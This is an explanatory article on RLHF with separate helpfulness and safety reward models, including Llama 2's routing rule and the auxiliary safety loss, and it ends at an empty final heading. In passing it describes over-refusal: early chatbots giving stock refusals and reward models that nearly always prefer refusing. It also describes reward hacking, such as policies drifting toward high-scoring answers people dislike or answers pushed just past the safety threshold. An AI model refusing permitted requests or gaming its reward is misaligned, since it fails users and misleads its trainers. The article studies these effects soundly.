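# Reward routing and the auxiliary safety loss in RLHF with several reward models

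## Why chatbots are trained with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The language model is then trained to give answers that score highly.

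Some developers train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They need a routing rule to determine which of the two scores each answer receives. Some also add a term called the auxiliary safety loss to the safety model's training, which teaches it to classify answers as safe or unsafe. The reference case for both is Llama 2-Chat, a family of chatbots that Meta released in July 2023. It is old for the field, but Meta published its formulas and test figures in unusual detail.

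### The training pipeline

RLHF starts from a pretrained language model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers first train it on prompts paired with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) stopped collecting these examples for *Llama 2* at 27,540. By then, the model's answers were often as good as the handwritten ones, so annotators could spend their time comparing answers instead.

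For each comparison, an annotator writes a prompt, reads answers from two versions of the chatbot and picks the better one. Meta's annotators also marked how much better it was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Over 14 weekly batches, they produced about 1.4 million comparisons, covering both helpfulness and safety.

These pairs train the reward model. Meta started each of its reward models from a copy of the chatbot and replaced the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a number. Meta used a copy because a reward model with less knowledge than the chatbot might give high scores to invented facts.

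In the last stage the chatbot, which the field now calls the policy, answers prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards the ones that scored well. The trouble is that the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. Push hard enough and the policy drifts into answers that score high and that people dislike, a failure known as reward hacking. The usual guard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Llama 2's version is

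$$R(g \mid p) = \tilde{R}_c(g \mid p) - \beta \, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(g \mid p) \parallel \pi_0(g \mid p)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $g$ is the answer and $\tilde{R}_c$ is the rescaled score from the reward models. The policy in training is $\pi_\theta$, and the policy it started from is $\pi_0$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how much the two policies differ in the probabilities they assign to answers, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the training objective penalizes that difference. Meta set $\beta$ to 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

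Several algorithms can do the work of this last stage:

- **Proximal policy optimization (PPO)** compares each answer's score with the score that an extra network, the value model, predicted. It moves the policy up or down accordingly, with a cap on the size of each step.
- **Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and measures each against the group's average. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, a group has 16 answers, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
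- **Rejection sampling** draws many answers to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes the policy on it. Meta relied on this alone for the earlier versions of Llama 2-Chat and later ran PPO on top.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** trains the policy straight on the preference pairs. It needs no separate reward model, so it leaves a routing rule nothing to route. Safety can still enter the training: *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes SafeDPO, a variant that handles a safety constraint by supervised learning.

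### The ranking loss

Reward models usually learn from pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The training loss follows directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

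The prompt is $x$, the answer the annotator chose is $y_c$, and the rejected answer is $y_r$. If the reward model scores $y_c$ at 2.0 and $y_r$ at 0.5, the difference is 1.5. $\sigma$ converts this to a predicted 82% chance that a person would prefer $y_c$, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the prediction would fall to 18% and the loss would rise to 1.70, so training would adjust the model strongly to reverse the order (own example and arithmetic).

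Adding ten to both scores gives 12.0 and 10.5. The difference is still 1.5, so the loss does not change. Because the ranking loss sets no zero point, a score of 2.0 may belong to an excellent answer or to the less bad of two terrible ones. This limitation is less tolerable when judging whether an answer is dangerous than when judging which of two recipes is clearer.

### One label, two questions

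A single preference label works well when annotators judge answers on a single criterion. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two criteria, in which a user asks how to become a serial killer. Answer A refuses and points out the legal risks, while answer B does what the user asked and is more complete and better structured. B is therefore more helpful, but A is less harmful. An annotator asked only which answer is "better" must decide how to weigh harm against helpfulness, and the reward model receives only the resulting label. Two annotators who agree entirely about what A and B contain can therefore give opposite labels.

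Dai and colleagues measured the effect of asking about helpfulness and safety separately by collecting labels both ways on answers from their first round of training. With one overall question, crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. With two questions, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Researchers inspected a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of those from the two-question method, but fewer than 80% of those from the single question. So separating the questions removes some of the noise, though people still disagree about a third of the time on each. A policy trained on the single-question labels became clearly more helpful, but its safety improved much less than that of the policy trained with their full method. The two policies were also trained with different algorithms, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the labels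 contributed.

The scores from trained reward models conflict in the same way. Touvron and colleagues give two examples, scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. A refusal to help a dealer sell cars that don't run gets 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness, while an explanation of how Ponzi schemes work gets 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. The car dealer is an easy case, but the Ponzi answer is more debatable because it is roughly what an encyclopaedia would print and ends with a warning that such schemes are illegal. A low safety score beside a high helpfulness score can therefore mean either a harmful answer or an ordinary answer on a disreputable subject.

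### Where the tension was first measured

The idea that helpfulness and safety conflict goes back to Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, who knew of no earlier study of it when they wrote *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They used two sets of conversations. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In the other, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour, or "red-team" the model, and picked the more harmful answer.

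A reward model trained on only one of these datasets did significantly worse than chance on the other. A reward model that had learned nothing about harm would get half the pairs right by luck, so one that falls well below half must have learned a preference that runs the wrong way. For example, it might give a high score to any full and cooperative answer, including one that helps plan a bank robbery.

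The tension between helpfulness and harmlessness also made some early chatbots less useful. Many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on a red-teaming prompt, and a policy learns to say it far more easily than it learns to be useful. Their data made the problem worse because workers had picked the more harmful answer at each turn, so the dataset contained many examples of what to avoid but few good replies to harmful requests. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning stage.

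Anthropic nevertheless did not adopt two reward models. Bai and colleagues found that one model trained on a mixture of both datasets could learn to score both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that larger models did this much better. When they raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They guessed that such a model may first classify the type of conversation and then score it accordingly. If that is right, a large enough reward model does the routing internally, which weakens the case for a second one.

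More recent evidence points the other way, but only for small models. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's data, a third on helpfulness, a third on harmlessness and a third on both. The mixed models often did worse than the single-goal ones. On helpfulness tasks, they got right about 57% of the judgements that at least one single-goal model got right, and on harmlessness tasks about 62%. Even when the mixed models ranked answers correctly, their scores were closer to zero, so the signal was weaker.

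Tanwar and Atanasova traced the interference to particular neurons. Nearly half of the neurons they associated with helpfulness and harmlessness served both. When they copied the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model, activity from a helpfulness-only model and activity from a harmlessness-only model moved its judgements in opposite directions.

Single-goal training also has a drawback. On XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals, the harmlessness-only models were right on 98.7% of the prompts that a chatbot should refuse but only 5.8% of the prompts that it should answer, because they nearly always scored the refusal higher. A policy trained on such a reward model alone would learn to refuse very often. All 54 models came from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, which are tiny by current standards. Bai and colleagues also found the worst interference in their smallest models, so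 the two studies are compatible, but neither settles the question for a reward model of the size that a large developer would use today.

### Llama 2's case for two models

Meta chose two. Touvron and colleagues argue that a single reward model would have to pick the better of two answers and also tell adversarial prompts from innocent ones, and that splitting the work makes each model's task easier. Their main evidence is the accuracy with which each model picks the answer that annotators preferred, on its own kind of data and on the other kind:

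| | Safety test set | Helpfulness test set |
|---|---|---|
| Safety model | 64.5% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness model | 62.8% | 63.2% |

The helpfulness model beats the safety model by 7.0 points on the helpfulness set, while the safety model leads by only 1.7 points on the safety set (own subtraction). These figures show that a safety model ranks helpfulness pairs poorly. They are weak evidence for training a separate safety model, because the helpfulness model ranks safety pairs almost as well.

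The safety model is more accurate on clear-cut safety cases. Where annotators had called one answer "significantly better", it scored that answer higher 94.3% of the time on the safety set, against 89.9% for the helpfulness model. Touvron and colleagues hold that accuracy on such distinct pairs matters most for the finished chatbot. However, the helpfulness model's training data included some of Meta's safety pairs, which probably explains part of its accuracy here. The comparison also doesn't show whether two models are better than one. That would require testing the pair against a single model trained on all the data, and Touvron and colleagues compare their models only with each other and with outside models.

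Ranking accuracy may also be a poor measure of whether a reward model can tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Only 18% of Meta's safety pairs contained one safe and one unsafe answer. In the rest, both answers were safe or both were unsafe, so a reward model could rank most pairs correctly without being able to make this distinction. If a separate safety model is useful, it is more likely because it can make the distinction, which the auxiliary safety loss trains it to do.

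Developers still differ on whether they need a separate safety reward model. DeepSeek trained separate helpfulness and safety reward models for DeepSeek-R1, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026), a study of training with several rewards, also takes its helpfulness and safety signals from two models. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses one general reward model, even though its prompts come from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless collection. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a single context-aware judge for safety training that scores answers to both harmful and harmless tasks.

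None of these arrangements has removed the conflict between helpfulness and safety. Beam's developers nearly halved needless refusals by using a larger model in the same safety training, but the model became worse at refusing harmful requests. For chatbots that act through software tools, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that no order of safety and helpfulness training produced behaviour that was both safe and helpful, although the training data contained examples of it.

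A developer who keeps a separate safety model has to decide how to train it and when to use its score.

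## How the auxiliary safety loss changes the safety reward model

Adding ten to both scores of a pair leaves the ranking loss unchanged, and so does adding any amount that depends only on the prompt. Let $r(x,y)$ be the safety model's raw score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $b(x)$ be such an amount. With $b(x)$ added to both scores, the difference between the preferred answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$ is

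$$\big(r(x,y_c)+b(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_r)+b(x)\big)=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$$

Because $b(x)$ can vary between prompts, a score that separates safe answers from unsafe ones on one prompt may not do so on another.

Suppose a safety model gives safe answers a raw score of 2 and unsafe answers −2 on every prompt. Adding 4 to its scores on chemistry prompts and subtracting 4 on cooking prompts would preserve the order and ranking loss of each pair of answers to the same prompt. But unsafe chemistry answers would now score 2 and safe cooking answers −2, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts to 0.88 and 0.12 on a 0-to-1 scale (own example and arithmetic). A developer who treated everything below 0.5 as unsafe would misclassify both kinds of answer.

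Adding a margin to the ranking loss affects how far apart the two scores are, but it doesn't determine where zero lies, because $b(x)$ still cancels. Meta tested a margin $m$ in its helpfulness model, using the loss $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-m)$, with a larger $m$ where annotators had marked a stronger preference. Touvron and colleagues report that this raised average accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0% at best.

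Scores from real reward models don't drift as freely as those in the chemistry example. One network scores the answers to every prompt, and what it learns on one prompt carries over to others, so its scores are roughly comparable even without a classification term. To check this, Touvron and colleagues had three people rate each answer on a seven-point scale. They judged both of their reward models well calibrated against these ratings, and concluded that a single score was meaningful despite the pairwise training. However, they compared average scores with ratings, and an average over many prompts can hide large errors on particular prompts, which the ranking loss alone doesn't correct.

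### A fixed reference point

The auxiliary safety loss corrects them by using a label on each answer as well as the preference between the two. Touvron and colleagues give no formula for it, either where they set out the ranking loss or in the appendix that tests the addition. The clearest published version is the cost model from *Safe RLHF*. A cost model is a safety model with the sign reversed, so a positive score means harmful. For one pair, Dai and colleagues use the loss

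$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)$$

$C$ is the cost. The "winning" answer $y_w$ is the more harmful of the two, and $y_l$ is the less harmful. The labels $s_w$ and $s_l$ are $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a harmless one. The first term is the ordinary ranking loss. The other two terms are small when harmful answers have positive costs and harmless answers have negative costs.

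Dai and colleagues show that the extra terms are also comparisons, made against an imaginary answer $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that an answer $y$ counts as more harmful than $y_0$ is $\sigma(C(x,y)-0) = \sigma(C(x,y))$. Labelling $y$ harmful is therefore the same as recording that it is more harmful than $y_0$, and labelling it harmless is the same as recording that it is less harmful. Nobody has to write $y_0$, because the loss uses only its score. In slides for a conference talk, Dai and colleagues say they made the change because a standard Bradley-Terry model is adequate for helpfulness but not for harmlessness, which needs a threshold.

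For a safety score, where higher is better, the signs flip. With $t=+1$ for a safe answer, $t=-1$ for an unsafe one, and a weight $w$ on the classification part, the same loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r_c-r_r\big)-w\Big[\log\sigma\big(t_c\,r_c\big)+\log\sigma\big(t_r\,r_r\big)\Big]$$

where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the raw scores of the preferred and the rejected answer. Dai and colleagues use no separate weight, which amounts to $w=1$.

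Adding $b(x)$ to both scores now changes the loss. Suppose the raw scores are 12.0 and 10.5, which give a ranking loss of only 0.20. If both answers are unsafe, the classification part is about 22.5, and training pushes both scores down strongly. If the first is safe and the second unsafe, the classification part is about 10.5. The shift that minimizes it puts the scores at 0.75 and −0.75, with zero halfway between them, and lowers it to 0.77 (own arithmetic).

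The labels are essential for placing zero between safe and dangerous answers. Dai and colleagues also penalize the square of each score, with a coefficient of 0.01 in their second and third rounds of training. Combined with ranking alone, this penalty would also fix a zero point, because for a given difference between two scores, it is smallest when they are equally far from zero on opposite sides. But it would place zero between two dangerous answers as readily as between a dangerous answer and a safe one (own derivation).

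### Llama 2's labels and data

Meta's annotators labeled each answer as safe or unsafe while comparing answers for the safety dataset. In 18% of pairs one answer was safe and the other unsafe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. The preferred answer in the mixed pairs was always the safe one, because Meta excluded every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. Meta believed that people would also prefer the safer answer.

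Every 100 pairs therefore contain 88 unsafe answers, 18 from the mixed pairs and 70 from the pairs with two. The preferred answer is unsafe in 35 pairs, so the ranking loss pushes up the scores of about 40% of all unsafe answers. It also pushes down the scores of 47 of the 112 safe answers, or 42% (own arithmetic). These changes are correct for ranking the answers within a pair, but they don't indicate which side of the safety boundary an answer belongs on.

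The safety model's training data was 90% safety comparisons, from Meta's own set and Anthropic's harmlessness set, and 10% helpfulness comparisons. Touvron and colleagues found that the 10% particularly improved accuracy on pairs where both answers were safe, probably because annotators choosing between two harmless answers decide mostly on quality. As a result, the more useful of two equally harmless answers will tend to get a higher safety score.

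Meta collected the safety labels during its safety annotation, so the helpfulness comparisons and the outside data probably had none. If so, the auxiliary loss applied directly to only part of the safety model's training data.

### Where the two terms disagree

The ranking and classification parts of the loss push each score in the same direction when one answer is safe and the other is not, but they may conflict when both are unsafe. Suppose the preferred answer has a raw score of 1 and the rejected one −1, both are labeled unsafe, and the two parts of the loss have equal weight. Training lowers a score when its gradient is positive and raises it when its gradient is negative.

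| | Preferred answer, score 1 | Rejected answer, score −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking gradient | −0.119 | +0.119 |
| Classification gradient | +0.731 | +0.269 |
| Sum | +0.612 | +0.388 |

If two unsafe answers score 1 and −1 and the first is preferred, the ranking gradient is $1-\sigma(2)$ in size, and the classification gradient for each answer is $\sigma$ of its score. Ranking alone would raise the preferred answer's score, even though that answer is unsafe. With classification added, both scores fall. The preferred answer's score falls faster because its higher score gives it a larger classification gradient. A step of size 1 would take the scores to 0.388 and −1.388, narrowing the gap from 2 to about 1.78 (own example and arithmetic, treating the two scores as numbers that training can adjust directly).

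The conflict between ranking and classification fades as the scores fall. At −3 and −5 the gap is again 2, so the ranking gradients are the same, but the classification gradients have shrunk to 0.047 and 0.007. The ranking gradients are now larger, so the preferred answer's score rises slightly, the rejected answer's score falls, and the gap widens (own arithmetic). The loss allows a model to put both answers below zero in the right order, but until training gets there, moving an unsafe answer below zero may reduce ranking accuracy somewhat.

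### Llama 2's test of the loss

Touvron and colleagues trained the safety model with and without the auxiliary loss and compared the two on Meta's safety test set. Recall here is the share of unsafe answers that scored below 0.5, which corresponds to a raw score of zero.

| | Ranking loss only | With auxiliary safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy, all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Preferred answer safe, other unsafe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
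| Both answers safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Both answers unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Recall of unsafe answers | 73.0% | 90.4% |

Ranking accuracy rose slightly in all three kinds of pair, by 1.3 points at most, and without error bars it's hard to know whether the smaller gains are real. The auxiliary loss did no visible damage to ranking, even on pairs where the two terms can conflict. Recall improved much more. The share of unsafe answers that the model missed fell from 27.0% to 9.6%, a drop of almost two thirds (own arithmetic).

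This pattern is expected mathematically, because shifting both scores in a pair by the same amount doesn't change their order but directly affects recall at a fixed threshold. The ranking-only model already scored the safe answer above the unsafe one in 93.0% of mixed pairs. It had evidently learned a good deal about harm, but its scores for different prompts didn't share a boundary at 0.5.

The model could instead be catching more unsafe answers because it scores all answers lower. Subtracting 1 from every raw score, for example, would turn a score of 0.60 into 0.36 (own arithmetic). A developer could get the same effect without an auxiliary loss by raising the threshold. The loss is useful only if it lowers the scores of unsafe answers more than those of safe ones. Recall alone can't establish this, and Touvron and colleagues don't report precision, the share of answers below 0.5 that really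 were unsafe, or how many safe answers fell below 0.5. Recall at 0.5 is also weak evidence of how the model performs at the 0.15 threshold in Meta's routing rule.

Part of the gain may come from the prompts. In 82% of Meta's pairs, both answers have the same label. A classifier that ignored the answers and only predicted whether a prompt tends to get two safe or two unsafe replies could in principle be right on 91% of answers (own arithmetic, counting all of the 82% and half of the rest). The safety model does more than this, since it orders mixed pairs correctly 94.3% of the time. But the auxiliary loss also encourages the model to treat some prompts as dangerous in themselves, and a model that did so would give a good answer a low score if the question looked alarming. The most useful missing figure would be precision on harmless answers to harmless prompts that look harmful.

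Dai and colleagues report how often their cost model puts an answer on the correct side of zero, the boundary between safe and unsafe, across safe and unsafe answers together. This accuracy was 95.62% in the first of their three rounds, 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. The model's accuracy at ranking which answer was more harmful stayed between 74% and 76% throughout. From the second round on, researchers deliberately wrote prompts to break the chatbot, which probably made the labels harder to predict. Dai and colleagues also introduced the penalty on large scores in the second round, so the prompts may not fully explain the drop.

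### Whether labels alone would do

If the labels supply the threshold, a developer might drop the comparisons and train an ordinary classifier. DeepSeek-R1's safety model, for example, was trained on single labelled answers. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach, mainly on the grounds that the comparisons overwhelm the labels, so that a safe answer can get an unsafe score merely because the other answers were safer. Annotators who see $k$ answers to a prompt produce $k$ labels but $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons. Five answers give five labels and ten comparisons, and the imbalance grows with $k$.

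The count doesn't fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which classifies both answers in every pair. An answer that appears in four pairs is therefore classified four times. Five answers give ten ranking terms and twenty classification terms, and there are twice as many classification terms as ranking terms for any $k$.

The gradient sizes also show that comparison with a safer answer can't by itself push a safe answer's score below zero. If a safe answer's score has fallen to exactly zero and the safer answer in its pair scores above zero, the classification term pushes the first answer's score up with a gradient of 0.5. The ranking term pushes it down with a gradient of less than 0.5, because the model already ranks the pair correctly. The net push is therefore upward (own derivation, again treating scores as directly adjustable).

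The objection is stronger against a loss that counts each label once. If the other four answers all score 0.5, their combined downward push is 1.51, while the single label's upward push is 0.5. Even then, further training could undo the damage, because scores of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 would satisfy all ten comparisons and all five labels almost perfectly (own example and arithmetic). The damage may remain if training stops before it reaches such a solution, or if a penalty on large scores rules it out.

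Pandit and colleagues give examples of safe answers that the Safe RLHF cost model got wrong. In one, a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock, and the chatbot replies that it can't be done without a lockpick and suggests a locksmith. The Safe RLHF model rates this answer 0.80 for harm, while Pandit and colleagues' model rates it 0.05. The Safe RLHF model even rates a refusal to help extract government data at 0.70, compared with 0.35 from theirs. They attribute these errors to sensitivity to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical", which is a different fault from an excess of comparisons. Their own model matched human safety judgements about 92% of the time, but it also had different training data and a different starting model, so dropping the ranking loss may not be the reason for its success.

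Dai and colleagues tested the choice more directly by training a chatbot with the raw output of a safety classifier in place of their cost. GPT-4 judged the results against the original chatbot. The classifier improved harmlessness, but far less than the combined cost model did. They report the win rates only in a chart, so the size of the difference is uncertain. They also considered removing the classification from the cost model instead. That removes the threshold their constrained training depends on and leaves a fixed weighting of helpfulness against cost, which did worse at all seven weights they tried.

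The classifier probably performs poorly because its scores carry little information about degrees of harm. Early in training, the policy may produce only unsafe answers to a difficult prompt. If the classifier scores them all close to 0, the policy gets almost no signal about which to prefer. A ranking loss spreads the scores out, so the policy can improve by moving from a terrible answer to a bad one. Dai and colleagues similarly say that the comparisons provide a direction and the labels provide a threshold.

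### Choosing the weight

The weight of the classification loss has to be set largely by trial. For the pair of unsafe answers with scores of 1 and −1, a weight below about 0.16 lets the preferred answer's score keep rising at first, because the ranking term outweighs the label. Between 0.16 and 0.52, both scores fall and the gap between them widens. Above 0.52, both fall and the gap narrows (own arithmetic). These limits hold only for this pair, but they show that a small weight may leave an unsafe answer on the wrong side of zero for some time, while a large one loses information about severity.

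Published weights vary. Dai and colleagues use a weight equivalent to 1. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026), from Johns Hopkins University and Meta, balances the two objectives with a setting of 0.1. Touvron and colleagues give no weight for Llama 2, so nobody outside Meta can reproduce the 90.4% exactly. None of the three papers shows how the results change with the weight.

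### Label noise

Random label errors pull the best safety scores toward 0.5. Taken by itself, the classification term is smallest when the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the share of annotators who would call the answer safe. If one label in ten is wrong at random, the best score is 0.9 for a plainly safe answer and 0.1 for a plainly unsafe one. A score of 0.5 still marks the point where annotators split evenly (own derivation).

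Labeling errors that all go in the same direction are worse than random ones because they shift the boundary between safe and unsafe. If annotators regularly mark answers about lock-picking or drugs as unsafe whatever the content, the model will learn to do the same, and more data from the same annotators won't correct it. A single wrong label can also have a large effect when the case is easy. A safe answer with a raw score of 3 has a classification gradient of 0.05 if it is labeled correctly and 0.95 if it is not (own arithmetic), so the wrong label makes the gradient about twenty times as large.

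Some noise in the safety labels is unavoidable. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed on safety only about two thirds of the time, even after a selection test that cut some 200 candidates to 70. Meta dropped pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. This would have removed some labelling mistakes, but also cases where the annotator really thought the "unsafe" answer was better, from which a model could learn the most about where the boundary should be.

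### Boundaries that change with policy

Some disagreement about safety comes from different standards rather than error. Dai and colleagues' annotators could call an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which include violence and child abuse but also "controversial topics, politics" and unethical behaviour such as lying. A newspaper, a school and a game studio would each draw up a different list. With a fixed safety model, the list determines where zero falls, so changing the list means collecting new labels and retraining.

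Jiang and colleagues put the policy in the input instead. Their Configurable Safety Reward Model reads the conversation, the answer and a written safety policy $p$, and its score depends on how likely it considers the words "safe" and "unsafe" as a verdict:

$$S(x,y,p)=\log\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid x,y,p)}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid x,y,p)}$$

The score is zero when the two words are equally likely, so it can be used for both classification and ranking. The classification loss sets this zero point.

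The ranking loss works differently from Llama 2's. Besides ordinary comparisons between two answers, Jiang and colleagues use pairs in which the conversation and the answer are identical and only the policy text differs. The answer should get a higher safety score under the lenient policy $p_{\text{len}}$ than under the strict one $p_{\text{str}}$, by a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}=-\log\sigma\big(S(x,y,p_{\text{len}})-S(x,y,p_{\text{str}})-m\big)$$

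Jiang and colleagues print the two scores in the opposite order, which would train the model to rate an answer as safer under the stricter policy. That contradicts the rest of their description and is probably a misprint.

The classification term matters even more here than in an ordinary safety model, because any part of the score that depends only on the conversation and the answer cancels in these policy pairs (own derivation). From the pairs, the model can learn how a change of rules should move the score, but not whether the answer was harmful to begin with. It has to learn that from the labels and the ordinary comparisons.

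Jiang and colleagues made the policy pairs without new human annotation. For each category of harm, a language model listed specific kinds of violation, such as severed body parts under violence, and ranked them by severity. It then wrote a series of guidelines, each forbidding more of the list than the one before. A guideline meant to be stricter sometimes caught fewer violations than a looser one, so Jiang and colleagues kept a pair only if they were confident that the stricter guideline caught more than 95% of what the looser one caught. They inspected 100 of the remaining pairs by hand, and 85 had the intended order.

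A second method trained the model on unfamiliar rules. For each conversation, a language model generated one category that would make the answer unsafe and another that would make it safe. Jiang and colleagues added these to the policy or left them out, dropped some existing categories at random, and changed the label to match the new policy.

The finished model did well on policies it had not seen in training. On CoSApien, a test with custom safety policies, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.946, compared with 0.869 for the best other model. On DynaBench, which has longer and more intricate policies, the lead was narrower, at 0.758 to 0.734.

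Jiang and colleagues then removed the two kinds of generated data to measure the effect of each. The strictness pairs accounted for most of the improvement in ranking. On a test set built in the same way, they raised accuracy from 58.3% to 76.2%, and the invented categories added only 2.0 points more. Jiang and colleagues also credit the strictness pairs with most of the improvement in calibration, which they measure as the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. Their figures only partly support this. On CoSApien the error fell from 0.141 to 0.123 with the strictness pairs and then to 0.076 with the invented categories, and one of their two other test sets shows the same pattern. The classification term was present throughout, so these experiments don't test it, and Llama 2's comparison is still the more direct evidence about the auxiliary loss.

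An experiment by Jiang and colleagues on answers that break a single rule shows most clearly how far the boundary moves. The model classified 84.3% of these answers as unsafe under the full policy, 71.8% when the relevant rule was deleted, and 13.5% when the rule was replaced with explicit permission. The model evidently applies a general idea of harm from its training where the policy has no rule. That may be a sensible default, but a developer can't loosen this model's standards much just by leaving a rule out.

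Jiang and colleagues also used their model to train a chatbot, multiplying its safety score by a separate helpfulness score. They compared it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chatbot that they prompted to act as the safety judge. With reinforcement learning, their model produced a more helpful but less safe chatbot than Llama did in all five settings. In the setting based on an Arab publisher's policy, helpfulness was 4.75 with their model and 3.80 with Llama, while safety was 0.77 and 0.92. They attribute the difference to excessive caution in the chatbot trained with Llama. The combined score was higher with their model in every setting, but a developer who cared mainly about safety might still choose Llama. They did not study whether a chatbot could learn during training to give answers that literally break none of the rules but still do the harm the rules are meant to prevent.

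## How a prompt and its answer are sent to a reward model

Two reward models give every answer two scores, but the training algorithm needs one. For Llama 2, Meta kept one score and discarded the other. With $R_s$ as the safety score and $R_h$ as the helpfulness score, the rule for an answer $g$ to a prompt $p$ is

$$R_c(g\mid p)=\begin{cases}R_s(g\mid p) & \text{if } p \text{ has a safety tag, or } R_s(g\mid p)<0.15\\[2pt] R_h(g\mid p) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

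A safety tag is a label Meta put on training prompts that might draw out an unsafe answer. The safety threshold is 0.15.

### The tag and the threshold

Meta tagged the prompts before training, so a prompt's tag stays the same whatever the policy answers. The safety model has to score each new answer to check it against the threshold. The threshold matters only when the policy gives a dangerous answer to an untagged prompt, because answers to tagged prompts receive their safety score as the reward anyway.

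The tag can greatly change the score an answer receives, as Meta's two published examples of conflicting scores show. The table gives the score each answer would receive with and without a tag, based on our own application of the rule. The last row is a hypothetical case in which the Ponzi explanation has a slightly lower safety score.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Prompt tagged | Prompt not tagged |
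|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to help sell cars that don't run | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Explanation of how Ponzi schemes work | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| The same explanation, scored as less safe | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With tags on both prompts, training favours the refusal and discourages the explanation. Without them it does the reverse. Neither answer has changed.

The last row shows that the reward drops sharply below the threshold. If an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.98, its reward is 0.98 when its safety score is 0.16, but 0.14 when its safety score is 0.14. Training therefore strongly rewards moving answers just over the threshold. Making an answer safer beyond that point doesn't increase its reward, because the safety score no longer counts.

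The rule also replaces the helpfulness score with the safety score rather than subtracting from it, so an unsafe answer can score higher than a safe one that is just as useless. For example, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 receives 0.14, while a perfectly safe answer with the same helpfulness score receives 0.05. Using the lower of the two scores when the safety score is below the threshold would remove this advantage (own derivation). The advantage probably matters little once the policy can write helpful answers to most prompts.

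Every answer to a tagged prompt receives a safety score, but answers to an untagged prompt receive helpfulness scores if they pass the threshold and safety scores if they don't. A training algorithm that compares several answers to an untagged prompt may therefore compare scores from two different models. The threshold also requires more computation than the tag, because the safety model must score every answer to an untagged prompt and the helpfulness model must score every one that passes.

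### From the chosen score to the final reward

Meta then applied the logit function, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, to the chosen score, which reverses the sigmoid and turns a score between 0 and 1 back into a raw score. Next, Meta whitened the raw scores, which usually means subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. The last step was to apply a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. Meta found whitening important for stability and for balancing the reward against this penalty.

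For a batch of four answers, the first two steps give these values (own arithmetic):

| Chosen score | After the logit | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 1.18 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | −1.39 | −0.90 |
| 0.14 | −1.82 | −1.07 |

If the drift measure for the first answer is 20, with $\beta=0.01$ the penalty is 0.2 and the final reward is 0.98. Meta's PPO training used batches of 512 answers rather than four. Because routing comes before whitening, helpfulness and safety scores enter the same average.

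### Wrong tags and harmless-looking prompts

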